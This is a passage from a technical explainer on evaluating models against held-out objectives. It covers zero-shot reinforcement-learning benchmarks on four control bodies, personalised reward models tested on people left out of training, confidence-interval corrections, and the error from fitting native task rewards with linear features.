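where a* is the best candidate and â is the model's choice. The six values in the table have a standard deviation of 0.38, so the two models score 0.08 and 1.06.

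This divisor mixes differences between actions with differences between states and directions. If some robots start much faster than others, their values will differ a lot whatever they do, so the divisor grows and the normalised regret falls even though the choices are no better. A normalised regret of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that 5% of the achievable value was lost, and figures for different bodies aren't directly comparable. Dividing by the average regret of a random choice gives a clearer scale, with 0 for perfect choices and 1 for random ones. In the example, that average is 0.23, so the two models would score 0.13 and 1.74.

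*Effect error* is the average squared distance between predicted and true effects, divided by the average squared length of the true effects. A model that predicts no difference between the actions scores exactly 1, so a score above 1 is worse than predicting no effect.

Effect error alone doesn't determine whether a model picks the right action. In section 1, a model predicted an energy total of 6 instead of 5 for full throttle. Its effect error is 0.67/16, or about 0.04, yet it picks the wrong action under the hurried weighting. Predictions that are exactly three times the true values have an effect error of 4 but rank every action correctly.

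Small prediction errors still limit the regret, because the error bound in section 1 also applies to effects. If each prediction is within distance δ of the truth, then for any weighting of length one, every score is off by at most δ and the regret is at most 2δ. For the robot, δ is 0.67, so the regret is at most 1.33. Under the hurried weighting, it is 0.40.

### Results

Chen and colleagues compare their quotient model with five others. Two of these also train without rewards: a world model, which predicts the complete future, and a successor-feature model. Both have the same architecture as the quotient model, including a bottleneck that compresses each prediction into eight numbers.

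The other three baselines are reward-aware, meaning they train on the 32 training directions. Direct value prediction learns the value of an action from the state, the action and w. Task-TD uses temporal-difference learning, a standard technique that learns values partly from its own estimates of later values. The COCOA-style method estimates how much each action contributes to later rewards and uses these estimates to train a policy. Chen and colleagues call these baselines controlled proxies and say they don't reproduce every detail of the original methods.

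The first table gives action accuracy on the held-out directions, in percent, with the margins Chen and colleagues report. The second gives normalised regret, where lower is better.

| Method | Cartpole | Reacher | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Quotient model | 99.98 ± 0.03 | 95.5 ± 2.9 | 64.1 ± 1.2 | 31.3 ± 1.0 |
| World model | 25.2 ± 13.9 | 26.0 ± 5.9 | 26.9 ± 9.0 | 29.9 ± 1.1 |
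| Successor features | 42.4 ± 8.4 | 34.6 ± 6.5 | 37.1 ± 3.6 | 27.2 ± 1.0 |
| Direct value | 99.0 ± 0.8 | 85.3 ± 9.7 | 61.2 ± 5.2 | 26.7 ± 3.8 |
| Task-TD | 84.1 ± 7.7 | 67.7 ± 8.9 | 53.4 ± 5.0 | 29.0 ± 1.7 |
| COCOA-style | 64.5 ± 7.9 | 63.2 ± 13.3 | 59.6 ± 4.0 | 22.7 ± 3.6 |

| Method | Cartpole | Reacher | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient model | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.243 |
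| World model | 0.191 | 0.156 | 0.204 | 0.254 |
| Successor features | 0.141 | 0.110 | 0.145 | 0.272 |
| Direct value | 0.00007 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.285 |
| Task-TD | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.089 | 0.260 |
| COCOA-style | 0.085 | 0.019 | 0.063 | 0.313 |

The quotient model has the best average on every body. On Cartpole, Reacher and Cheetah, it is far ahead of the other two models that train without rewards, but direct value prediction comes close on Cartpole and Cheetah. Some of the gaps between models are smaller when measured by regret instead of accuracy. On Reacher, Task-TD is wrong on about a third of the questions, but its regret is about a tenth of the world model's, so most of its mistakes must add little regret.

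No method succeeds on Walker. The quotient model's 31% is better than the 20% expected from guessing, but the world model is only 1.4 points behind. Chen and colleagues treat Walker as a negative result and suspect that the bottleneck is the cause. The effects of the five actions add up to zero, so they span at most four dimensions in any one state. But those four dimensions can differ from state to state, and a single decoder with eight inputs has to handle them all.

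The quotient model's effect error rises from 0.000007 on Cartpole to 0.04 on Reacher, 0.45 on Cheetah and 1.05 on Walker. The world model and the successor-feature model have errors above 1 on all four bodies. The successor-feature model is still right on 35% of the Reacher questions and 37% of the Cheetah questions, so its predictions contain some information about the ranking. In one Reacher run, the correlation between predicted and true relative scores was 0.99 for the quotient model, 0.54 for the successor-feature model and 0.24 for the world model.

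### What the comparison can show

The split between training and held-out directions restricts only the three reward-aware methods, since the others train without any directions. The quotient model's 95.5% on Reacher measures how well it predicts effects there, and holding out 16 directions did not make its task harder.

The split is only a mild test of the reward-aware methods, because the 32 training directions span all four feature spaces. Scoring every model on the training directions too would show how much the split matters. If direct value prediction did much better on the training directions than on the held-out ones, it would be failing to generalise across objectives. If the two scores were about equal, its remaining errors would have some other cause. Training on fewer directions than there are features, say 8 for Walker, would make the test harder.

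The world model and the successor-feature model predicted badly overall, so their poor results don't show a specific failure on unseen rewards. Their normalised error on the whole future was about 0.92 to 0.93, where 1 is the score for predicting nothing useful, and most of what they had to predict was the added noise. Their predictions of effects were even worse, so they would have ranked actions badly under familiar rewards too. Chen and colleagues recommend further experiments that vary the amount of noise, the bottleneck, the coupling between branches, the horizon and the continuation policy. Removing the noise entirely would be especially informative, because it would show how much of the quotient model's advantage depends on it.

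Guessing is also a weak baseline. If one of Walker's candidate actions usually moves the body forward, whatever its posture, then a table of each candidate's average effect over the training states would choose well under many weightings without using the state. This baseline would be very easy to add, and it might beat 20% on Walker. Five of the six methods score between 26% and 32% there, which is what we might see if they had all learned little more than such averages.

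### Uncertainty over seeds and directions

The margins in the accuracy table are 1.96 standard errors over five seeds. That factor gives a 95% interval when the standard error is known precisely, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. If the results are normally distributed, a 95% interval from five runs needs a factor of 2.78, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The published intervals therefore cover the true mean only about 88% of the time and should be about 42% wider.

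This correction changes some comparisons. On Cartpole, the quotient model leads direct value prediction by 0.94 percentage points, or 2.2 standard errors of the difference if the runs are independent. That exceeds a threshold of 1.96 but not 2.78, which is roughly the right threshold here because nearly all the uncertainty comes from direct value prediction's five runs. The 10-point lead on Reacher is about 2.0 standard errors, so it also falls short of 2.78. The leads over the world model on Cartpole, Reacher and Cheetah are much larger and easily exceed the stricter threshold.

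If the methods share the same data within each seed, it is better to take the difference between two methods for each seed and compute a t interval from the five differences, because variation that affects both methods then cancels. Even a t interval can be misleading when accuracy is near 100%. For direct value prediction on Cartpole, the interval runs from 97.9% to 100.2%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Listing the five results is more informative in such cases.

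The choice of directions adds uncertainty beyond the variation between seeds. The 64,000 questions for each seed are not independent, because they combine 4,000 states with only 16 directions. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across directions, its average over 16 random directions has a standard error of 2.5 points, however many states the evaluator adds. If all five seeds use the same 16 directions, the spread between seeds won't reflect this uncertainty.

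A similar problem appears in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which evaluates a controller that decides whether an AI agent should act or hold back. Over 120 splits of the same pool of task families, the controller beat the best fixed action by 0.0092, with a standard error of 0.0016. This standard error reflects only variation in how the pool was split. Intervals that also allow for variation between families include zero, and the offline comparison does not establish an advantage on 89 unseen families.

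Evaluators who use reward directions can largely avoid this problem because new directions are easy to generate. They can draw a fresh set for each seed and use hundreds instead of 16. With the same spread of 10 points, using 400 directions reduces this part of the standard error to 0.5 points.

Testing more directions also shows how accuracy varies between them. The quotient model would still average 95.5% on Reacher if it were perfect on 15 directions and right only 28% of the time on the sixteenth. Chen and colleagues plot the full distribution of regret for one Reacher run, and nearly all the questions have negligible regret. But the plot pools the directions, so it doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are concentrated in a few of them.

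For a model that predicts effects, the evaluator can calculate the direction with the largest value error. Let e be the difference between the predicted and true effect of an action, and let M = E[eeᵀ], averaged over states and actions. The mean squared value error under w is wᵀMw. Its average over all directions of length one is the sum of M's eigenvalues divided by d. Its maximum over those directions is the largest eigenvalue, which can be up to d times the average, or 24 times for Walker.

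The model may not make its worst choices in the direction with the largest value error, though. In section 1, the robot's model chose wrongly under the hurried weighting, even though its value error was smaller there than under the thrifty one. The evaluator should therefore also search for high regret by computing it for thousands of directions from the stored totals. The highest of thousands of estimates will be high partly by chance, so it is best to find the worst direction on half of the test states and report its regret on the other half.

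## Testing preference-trained reward models on people left out of training

In a control task, the evaluator can make up an objective and use the simulator to compute the right answer. For a language model, the objectives belong to people. The evaluator can apply the same test by treating each person as a vector of weights on features of the response. People can rarely state their weights, but they can say which of two responses they prefer. Developers therefore train the reward model on comparisons from one group of people, and the evaluator checks whether it ranks responses correctly for people outside that group.

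### From comparisons to weights

Suppose a response has two features, how detailed it is and how plain its language is. Response A has features (3, 1) and response B has (1, 2), so they differ by (2, −1). Under the Bradley-Terry model from section 1, a person with weights (0.6, 0.8) prefers A with probability σ(2 × 0.6 − 0.8) = σ(0.4), or 60%. For someone with weights (−0.6, 0.8), who dislikes detail, the probability is σ(−2), or 12%.

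Training works in the other direction, from people's choices to the reward function that makes those choices most probable. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). For the first person, the loss is 0.51 if she picks A and 0.91 if she picks B.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels, as the added noise did in Chen and colleagues' quotient model. The length of the weight vector made no difference to rankings in the control tasks, but here a longer vector describes someone who chooses more consistently. For example, doubling the first person's weights raises her probability of choosing A from 60% to 69%.

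Ordinary training pools everybody's comparisons and learns one reward for the average person. Barreto and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on reward features, give the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the more popular answer then disappoints 49% of its users every time. Their *reward-feature model* instead gives person h the reward

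r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

for response y to prompt x. A language model with d outputs in place of its usual last layer computes φ. The first stage of training fits φ and a weight vector for every rater together, which requires an anonymous label on each comparison showing who made it. The second stage, which fits a new person's weights to a few of her comparisons while φ stays frozen, is logistic regression on feature differences. That is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local optimum.

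An evaluator can't replace the new people with random weights w over the learned features, because nobody has said which response is right under a random w. A uniform draw would also depend on the scale of each feature, as in section 2, and that scale is arbitrary for learned features.

Holding out comparisons isn't enough to test whether a reward model works for new people, because new comparisons from the training raters test only whether it handles new pairs. Barreto and colleagues call generalising to new pairs from the same raters intra-user generalisation, and generalising to new people inter-user generalisation. They point out that an earlier method, variational preference learning, had been tested only for intra-user generalisation, on the same four raters used in training.

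### Five hundred constructed users

Barreto and colleagues constructed synthetic users so that they could control how much the users disagree. They defined 13 features that a program can compute from the text, such as the length of the response, its proportion of adverbs and the share of its words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user has a weight of +1 for every feature they like and −1 for every feature they dislike, and always prefers the response with the higher weighted sum of features. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. In the main comparison, a user likes each feature with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

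Sixty such users were the raters for the training set of about 61,000 response pairs. The researchers then drew 500 other users and tested the model on about 100 comparisons for each. The model never saw the 13 features and had to learn its own from the raters' choices. The version below learned 32. The margins are 99% intervals over five runs.

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy on the user's other comparisons |
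|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 ± 2.2% |
| 5 | 58.9 ± 0.6% |
| 10 | 70.5 ± 1.8% |
| 30 | 76.6 ± 7.9% |
| 50 | 77.7 ± 3.3% |
| 90 | 79.0 ± 1.7% |

A pooled model, which makes no distinction between users, scored 62.6 ± 2.5%. The personalised model beat it with 10 comparisons from a new user but did worse with 5 or fewer. With so few comparisons, pulling the new user's weights towards the raters' average would probably help. The jump between 5 and 10 comparisons is much larger than the other steps, and Barreto and colleagues don't explain it. The interval at 30 is so wide that it overlaps the one at 10, so the rows for 50 and 90 give the clearest evidence that more comparisons help.

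The pooled model's score is close to a simple geometric estimate. A typical user has 9 likes and 4 dislikes, while the average user leans towards liking everything. The cosine of the angle between their reward directions is (9 − 4)/13, so the angle is about 67 degrees. If the differences between responses were spread evenly in all directions, two users at that angle would disagree on 67/180 of all pairs, and even a perfect model of the average user would be right only 63% of the time. The real feature differences aren't evenly spread, but the match suggests that more training data wouldn't help the pooled model much.

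Refitting only the last layer of the pooled model for each new user hardly helped, giving 62.9%. The model's features had been trained without using information about who made each choice, so reweighting them could not recover the differences between people.

The 60 training raters' weights almost certainly span the 13-dimensional weight space, so the 500 held-out users' weights are linear combinations of them. Roughly 5% of the held-out users also have exactly the same likes and dislikes as someone in the training group. Two users drawn at random match on one feature with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and on all 13 with probability 0.58¹³, or about 1 in 1,200, and each held-out user has 60 raters to match. These duplicates are too few to change the result much, but their share grows quickly when users agree more. If each feature is liked with probability 0.94, over 40% of all users like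 every feature. An evaluator who varies the level of agreement should remove held-out users who duplicate a training rater.

Barreto and colleagues also used the rewards to choose responses. Two language models wrote 40 responses to each test prompt, and the pooled and personalised models each selected the one they scored highest. The better selection was the one with the higher true reward for the constructed user. The personalised model, fitted on 30 comparisons, won more often than the pooled one, and its share of wins grew with the number of candidates. The responses came from different language models from those in the training data, so the result also involves a mild input shift.

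The researchers also put ten of a user's comparisons into the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general language models from 2024, and asked for the user's next choice. Both performed at chance. For a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with ten, so it apparently ignored the examples and relied on general judgement. Both models are several generations old, so their failure is no evidence about current models.

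### More raters or more comparisons

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far the loss measured on the training comparisons can lie from the average loss over the whole population. Let m be the number of raters, n the number of comparisons from each, and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a fixed model whose losses lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

[g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))] / 3m, where g = ln(2/δ).

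V_within is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is the variance of people's average losses, which is large if the model suits some people much better than others. Only V_within is divided by n, so asking the same raters more questions improves the estimate of each rater's average loss but doesn't show how other people's averages differ from theirs.

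The table takes V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 as an illustration, which makes g equal to 3.69.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.102 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 0.067 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.062 |
| 60 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.027 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.015 |

With 60 raters, going from 10 comparisons each to 100 takes 5,400 more comparisons and lowers the bound by only 0.005. Collecting 6,000 comparisons from 600 people instead lowers the bound to 0.015. Similarly, in the control tasks, thousands of extra states could not make up for having only 16 directions. In the experiments, accuracy on held-out users also rose as the number of raters went from 20 to 100, with about the same number of comparisons per rater.

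For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest with one comparison per rater. That design doesn't suit the reward-feature model, which has to fit 32 weights for each rater and can't do so from a single comparison. The bound applies to measuring a fixed model's loss, and learning the features has other data requirements.

The bound also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve. When Barreto and colleagues drew raters and held-out users from different distributions, accuracy fell for both models, but much more for the pooled model.

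For a model chosen by training, a second bound adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models. The general estimate of that number has an exponent containing the product of the number of people, the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses, so even its logarithm is extremely large, though a version for logistic regression on fixed embeddings avoids this problem. The formulas are therefore more useful for deciding how to spend an annotation budget than for predicting a particular reward model's error.

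### Fitted weights and given weights

The control tasks were a zero-shot test because the evaluator supplied w. For held-out people, w has to be estimated, and the error can be large. Ten yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 8,192 constructed users, so they can't identify every user even if the features are perfect.

The evaluator can partly separate error in the weights from the effect of poor features by collecting more comparisons from the same new users. Accuracy rose from 70.5% with 10 comparisons to 79.0% with 90, so at least 8.5 points of the error at 10 come from the weights. The remaining 21 points come from poor features and any error left in the weights. With constructed users, the evaluator can separate the two more cleanly by fitting weights on the 13 true features, using the same 10 comparisons. These users follow a linear rule without noise, so any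 shortfall from 100% would come from the weights alone.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits almost the same model but requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. If the two components are detail and plainness, no such weighting describes someone who dislikes detail. Training can get around this by learning another component that falls as detail rises, but this uses up one of the limited number of components. The restriction may help when a new user has made only a few comparisons, because it leaves fewer weightings to choose from. It also prevents the model from scaling up the weights for people who choose more consistently.

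LoRe divides each training user's loss by that user's number of comparisons, so people with many comparisons don't dominate the shared components. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicts unseen users' preferences better than earlier methods on several preference datasets.

Both methods require training data that records who made each comparison. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) remove this requirement in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They take an existing model's internal vector for the preferred response in each pair and subtract the vector for the rejected one. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a separate reward. They call the result a Decomposed Reward Model.

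To adapt to a new preference, the method measures the loss Lᵢ of each of 100 such rewards on a few examples and gives reward i a weight proportional to exp(−Lᵢ). A reward with an average loss of 0.3 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.7. The rule is simple and fast, but it treats each reward separately, whereas logistic regression accounts for how the features work together.

Luo and colleagues hold out attributes such as humour and scientific rigour instead of people. Applied to a small reward model with five examples per attribute, their method raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0%. They also ran a valuable control that replaces the 100 principal directions with random ones and keeps the weighting rule. The better of two random versions reached 84.8%, so reweighting random directions gave nearly three quarters of the improvement. On a larger reward model, their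 method raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1%, while the better random version reached 87.5%, about a third of the gain. Anyone who claims that learned features generalise to new people should run this control too.

A user can also state the preference in words. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models on preferences stated this way, without any adaptation examples. Seven language models wrote four responses to each original prompt, in styles that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then saw all four and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that response the only suitable one. For a question about armed robbery, it wrote one prompt requesting a precise legal definition and another requesting an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets and includes two paraphrases of each prompt.

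With this design, a general preference for one style scores no better than chance. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time. The strongest of the 24 reward models tested scored 69.97% on pairs, and the best score for choosing among four was 49.27%. If the three comparisons needed for a correct choice were independent, a model that got 70% of pairs right would pick the best of four only 34% of the time, so the mistakes must cluster on some prompts. Two models trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, reached only about 55% on pairs and 30% among four.

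Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of the sets. DeepSeek-V3.2 was both a reviewer and one of the models tested. The scores measure how well a reward model follows a stated style, which is easier to verify than an unstated preference.

### How far a new reward is from the known ones

A reward learned from preferences may not come with a list of features, so the evaluator may not be able to check whether its weights lie in the span of the training weights. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) measure this on responses instead. They start with language models already trained with reinforcement learning on different rewards, and try to predict what the same training on a new reward would produce.

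Their method uses a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty, then the best policy for reward r is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Taking logarithms shows that the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), equals r/β plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old rewards, its log-ratio is therefore the same weighted sum of the old log-ratios, up to such a term. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and the starting model gives each with probability 0.5. Training for helpfulness makes the odds of A against B 4 to 1, and training for brevity makes them 1 to 9. For the average of the two rewards, the predicted odds are √4 × √(1/9) = 2/3, so the model would give A 40% of the time.

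For a new reward, PoEM scores a small set of responses, subtracts each prompt's average score and fits the scores as a weighted sum of the known log-ratios. The *coverage* is the share of the variation in scores that this fit explains on responses left out of the fitting:

coverage = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared scores).

Hamidieh and colleagues held out each of 50 trained models in turn and predicted it from others in its group. They count a prediction as failed if it recovers less than half of the reward gained in real training and is no closer to the trained model than the starting model was. Three of the 23 predictions with high coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage.

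Coverage can be high even when the rewards themselves don't combine linearly. Among 20 models trained on different text rewards, the log-ratios varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards. Reinforcement learning seems to change their starting model in a limited number of ways, some of which serve several rewards.

The threshold for "high" was 0.3 for two groups of models, but every value in the third group was lower, so the researchers split that group at its median. In another group, coverage was near zero, but the predictions still recovered more than half of the gain because the reward models largely agreed with one another. Most of the experiments used a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A small set of responses can also miss rare ones that a new reward would strongly favour.

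The same calculation would be useful for held-out people whenever numerical scores are available. The evaluator could fit a new person's scores as a weighted sum of the training raters' scores, then report the share of the new person's scores that the sum explains alongside the accuracy. If the sum explains almost all of that person's scores, good accuracy on them is weak evidence of generalisation.

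### Constructed users and real people

As section 1 noted, assuming a linear reward restricts little when the features can be chosen freely. Here, a model with m features can fit any m raters exactly by using each rater's own reward as a feature. The assumption that people's rewards are linear in shared features has content only because d, the number of features, is small. It then implies that a limited number of features learned from some people can also represent other people's rewards, which can be tested only on people left out of training.

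The constructed users make this easier because they share the same 13 features, feel equally strongly about each, and never contradict themselves. Real people sometimes do, which limits the accuracy any model can reach. Suppose a person gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked the same question twice. If she is equally consistent on all pairs, she gives her usual answer with probability q, where q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8. This gives q = 0.89, so a perfect model of her would be right 89% of the time. An evaluator should repeat some comparisons with each held-out person to estimate this limit.

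As a step towards real preferences, Barreto and colleagues used public reward models as the users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. They trained on comparisons labelled by all but one of these models, then fitted weights for the remaining one from 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the pooled model in most cases.

Each of these reward models was trained on human choices but represents the average taste of many people, so the models tend to agree. The researchers kept only the examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, so the accuracies apply to contested pairs and can't be compared with scores on ordinary ones. The experiment also has very few raters. With seven, and the variances assumed in the earlier table, the error bound is 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with unlimited comparisons. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger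 advantage with individual people because averaging has probably smoothed out many differences, but that can't be confirmed from this experiment.

Using real people also limits what an evaluator can test, because a held-out person in a recorded dataset has compared only certain pairs and is no longer available to judge new responses. Bose and colleagues note that researchers then turn to automatic judges, which usually assume a single ranking for everybody. Testing personalised responses therefore requires people who can come back and judge them.

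### Whether a component measures what its label says

Some reward models have named components. ArmoRM, a public model, computes 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, then uses a small network to weight them according to the prompt. Hamidieh and colleagues used its helpfulness and harmlessness components as training rewards. If the labels were accurate, an evaluator could choose meaningful weightings directly, as they can with speed and energy use.

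How often a reward component agrees with people's overall choices is a poor test of whether its label is accurate. A component could measure verbosity perfectly and still disagree with most of their choices, because readers often prefer the shorter answer. In an informal, unreviewed analysis of ArmoRM, the verbosity component scored the preferred response higher in only 39% of 800 ordinary pairs. But on pairs that human raters had scored very differently for verbosity and similarly for everything else, it scored the more verbose response higher 95% of the time.

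On the roughly 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness component was right 67% of the time and the safety component 71%. The 4-point gap may be chance with so few pairs, but the helpfulness label means little if the safety component does just as well.

Overlap between components also affects the weights fitted for a person. In the same analysis, ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94. Moving weight from one to the other hardly changes a logistic regression's predictions, so the model may predict someone's choices well even though its weights misrepresent what she values. A held-out direction that rewards helpfulness and penalises correctness equally would rank responses by the small differences between the two scores, which may be mostly noise.

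Attaching labels afterwards has similar problems. Luo and colleagues searched 100 of their principal directions for the best match to each attribute, and the best match for humour was right on 96% of the examples. Choosing the best of 100 on the test examples inflates the score, but not enough to explain this result, since the best of 100 sets of random guesses on 80 examples would score about 64%. However, the same direction was among the best for user-friendliness, so "humour" is too narrow a name for it. Before using a label to define a held-out objective, an evaluator should build pairs that differ mainly in that attribute and check that the labelled direction ranks them better than the other directions do.

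## Checking the result against returns on the tasks' own rewards

Chen and colleagues took their four bodies from the tasks Cartpole Swingup, Reacher Easy, Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, each with its own reward. A policy's *native task return* is the total it receives under the task's own reward in one episode.

Native return is a harder test because the native reward may not be a weighted sum of the features, and because the policy has to choose well at every step, including in states that its own mistakes led to. An episode is also far longer than the 12 steps of a ranking question, which take 0.12 seconds in Cartpole. The pole starts out hanging down, and the cart has to rock it back and forth until it stands upright, so a model could rank every push correctly over that long and still be unable to do the task.

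### What the four tasks reward

The suite keeps these rewards between 0 and 1. Most use a function that equals 1 inside a target range and falls off outside it, because multiplying or averaging such terms keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the table, g(z) stands for 0.1 to the power z², a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at z = 0 and 0.1 at z = 1.

| Task | Reward for one step |
|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | (1 + cos θ)/2 × (1 + g(x/2))/2 × (1 + g(ω/5))/2 × (1 − u²/5) |
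| Reacher Easy | 1 if the fingertip touches the target, otherwise 0 |
| Cheetah Run | v/10, but never below 0 or above 1 |
| Walker Walk | [3h + (1 + cos α)/2]/4 × (1 + 5v)/6, with v limited to the range 0 to 1 |

For Cartpole, θ is the pole's angle from upright, x is the cart's distance from the centre, ω is the pole's angular speed, and u is the control, which lies between −1 and 1. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.cartpole*, which ports the task to another robot simulator, multiplies the same four factors. The first factor is linear in cos θ, which is one of the observations. Together, the other three multiply it by a number between 0.2 and 1. The last factor depends on the control, which the observations don't include.

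Reacher's reward is the least linear of the four. The task's observations include the offset from the fingertip to the target as two coordinates, and the reward is highest when both are zero. A weighted sum of the coordinates keeps rising in one direction instead, so an arm that maximised it would move past the target.

Cheetah's reward is the closest to linear. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, describe it as proportional to forward velocity, v, up to 10 metres per second. Running backwards earns 0 at any speed. Even between these limits, the reward isn't quite linear in the observations, because v is the speed of the body's centre of mass, while the observations give the speeds of the torso and the joints. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, added v to the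 recorded Cheetah states so that the task's own reward would be a function of the state.

In Walker's formula, α is the torso's lean, v is the forward speed in metres per second, and h equals 1 when the torso is at least 1.2 metres high and falls off below that. Height and cos α are both observations, but the reward multiplies posture by speed. A Walker that moves upright at 1 metre per second earns 1.00. Standing still earns 0.17, sliding at the same speed with the torso horizontal and 0.3 metres up earns 0.13, and lying still earns 0.02. A linear reward would have to add the separate benefits of posture and speed, so it would give 0.28 for walking upright instead of 1.00.

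### Fitting the native reward with the features

To use a native reward in a model built for linear ones, the evaluator first needs the weighting that comes closest to it. Touati and colleagues label a sample of states with the reward r and use least squares:

w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr].

Adding a constant to the fit helps. The constant adds the same amount to every action's value over a fixed number of steps, so it can't change the ranking.

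Suppose the delivery robot's native reward is 1 for each step at a speed from 2 to 3, and 0 otherwise. In section 1, coasting led to speeds 1 and 2, half throttle to 2 and 4, and full throttle to 4 and 4. With a discount factor of 0.5, the native values are 0.5, 1 and 0, so half throttle is best.

A least-squares fit to the six steps gives a weight of −0.38 for speed and 0.29 for energy. The fit explains 48% of the variance in the reward, and its largest error is 0.46. Applied to the true successor features (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5), it gives scores of −0.48 for coasting, −0.67 for half throttle and −0.87 for full throttle. A perfect predictive model would therefore coast and lose 0.5. No other weights would help, because half throttle's vector lies midway between the other two, so its score can never exceed both of theirs.

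The loss of 0.5 is *projection error*, which comes from replacing the native reward with a weighted sum of features. *Prediction error* comes from the model's errors in predicting those features. If the model predicts an energy total of 7 for full throttle instead of 5, full throttle scores −0.29 and the model chooses it. The total loss is then 1, with 0.5 from projection and 0.5 from prediction.

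Adding the square of the speed as a feature would remove the projection error, since 2.5 × speed − 0.5 × speed² − 2 equals the native reward at speeds 1, 2 and 4. The model would then have to predict the squared speed as well. Chen and colleagues note that more features can bring the fit closer to the native reward but also add quantities that the model can predict incorrectly.

The fit depends on which states the evaluator samples. If Cheetah's recorded speeds are spread evenly around zero, least squares gives a slope of 0.05 per metre per second, half the true slope for forward running. The fitted reward also penalises running backwards, while the native reward does not. Suppose one action leads to speeds of −4 and then 4, while another leads to 1 and 1. Ignoring discounting, the first action scores higher under the native reward, by 0.4 to 0.2, but the second scores higher under the fitted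 reward, by 0.1 to 0. The fit is therefore worth reporting separately for exploratory data and for states that a competent policy visits.

Sparse rewards cause a different problem, because a small sample may contain no rewarded state. Frans and colleagues, whose method uses only 32 labelled states, make sure the sample for a goal-reaching reward includes the goal.

### How much a poor fit can cost

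Chen and colleagues prove a bound that covers both kinds of error. Let ε be the largest gap between the native reward and the fitted one, W the length of the fitted weight vector, and δ the largest distance between a predicted and a true effect. Let m = 1 + γ + γ² + … be the sum of the discount factors over the horizon.

Replacing the native reward by the fitted one changes each action's value by at most mε. An effect is the difference between an action's value and the average over actions. Each of these can be off by mε, so the effect can be off by 2mε. The model's own mistakes add at most Wδ, so each score A is within η = 2mε + Wδ of its estimate Â. For the best action a* and the model's choice â,

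regret = [A(a*) − Â(a*)] + [Â(a*) − Â(â)] + [Â(â) − A(â)]

≤ η + 0 + η = 2Wδ + 4mε.

The middle term is never positive, because the model chose the action with the highest estimated score.

With 12 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, m = (1 − 0.95¹²)/0.05, or about 9.2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no choice can lose more than 9.2, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.25. This threshold is the same for longer horizons, because the bound and the largest possible loss are both proportional to m.

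A small change to the proof halves the last term. The error in the average over actions is the same for a* and â, so it cancels when we compare them. This leaves mε for each of the two actions, so the bound becomes 2Wδ + 2mε, which is uninformative only once ε reaches 0.5. A constant reward of 0.5 is within 0.5 of any reward between 0 and 1, so a linear fit has to be more accurate than that constant for the bound to be informative.

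By this standard the four tasks differ a great deal:

- For Cheetah, ε is close to zero if the speed stays between 0 and 10, and at least 0.1 if it ranges from −4 to 4.
- For Walker, the four postures and speeds above already force an error of at least 0.18 somewhere.
- For Cartpole, ε can approach 0.4, because the other factors can still bring the reward down to nearly 0.2 when the pole is upright.
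- For Reacher, ε is at least 0.5. Take two offsets on opposite sides of the target, both earning 0, with the other observations equal. The fitted reward at the target is the average of its values at those two points, so it can't be near 1 at the target and near 0 at both of them.

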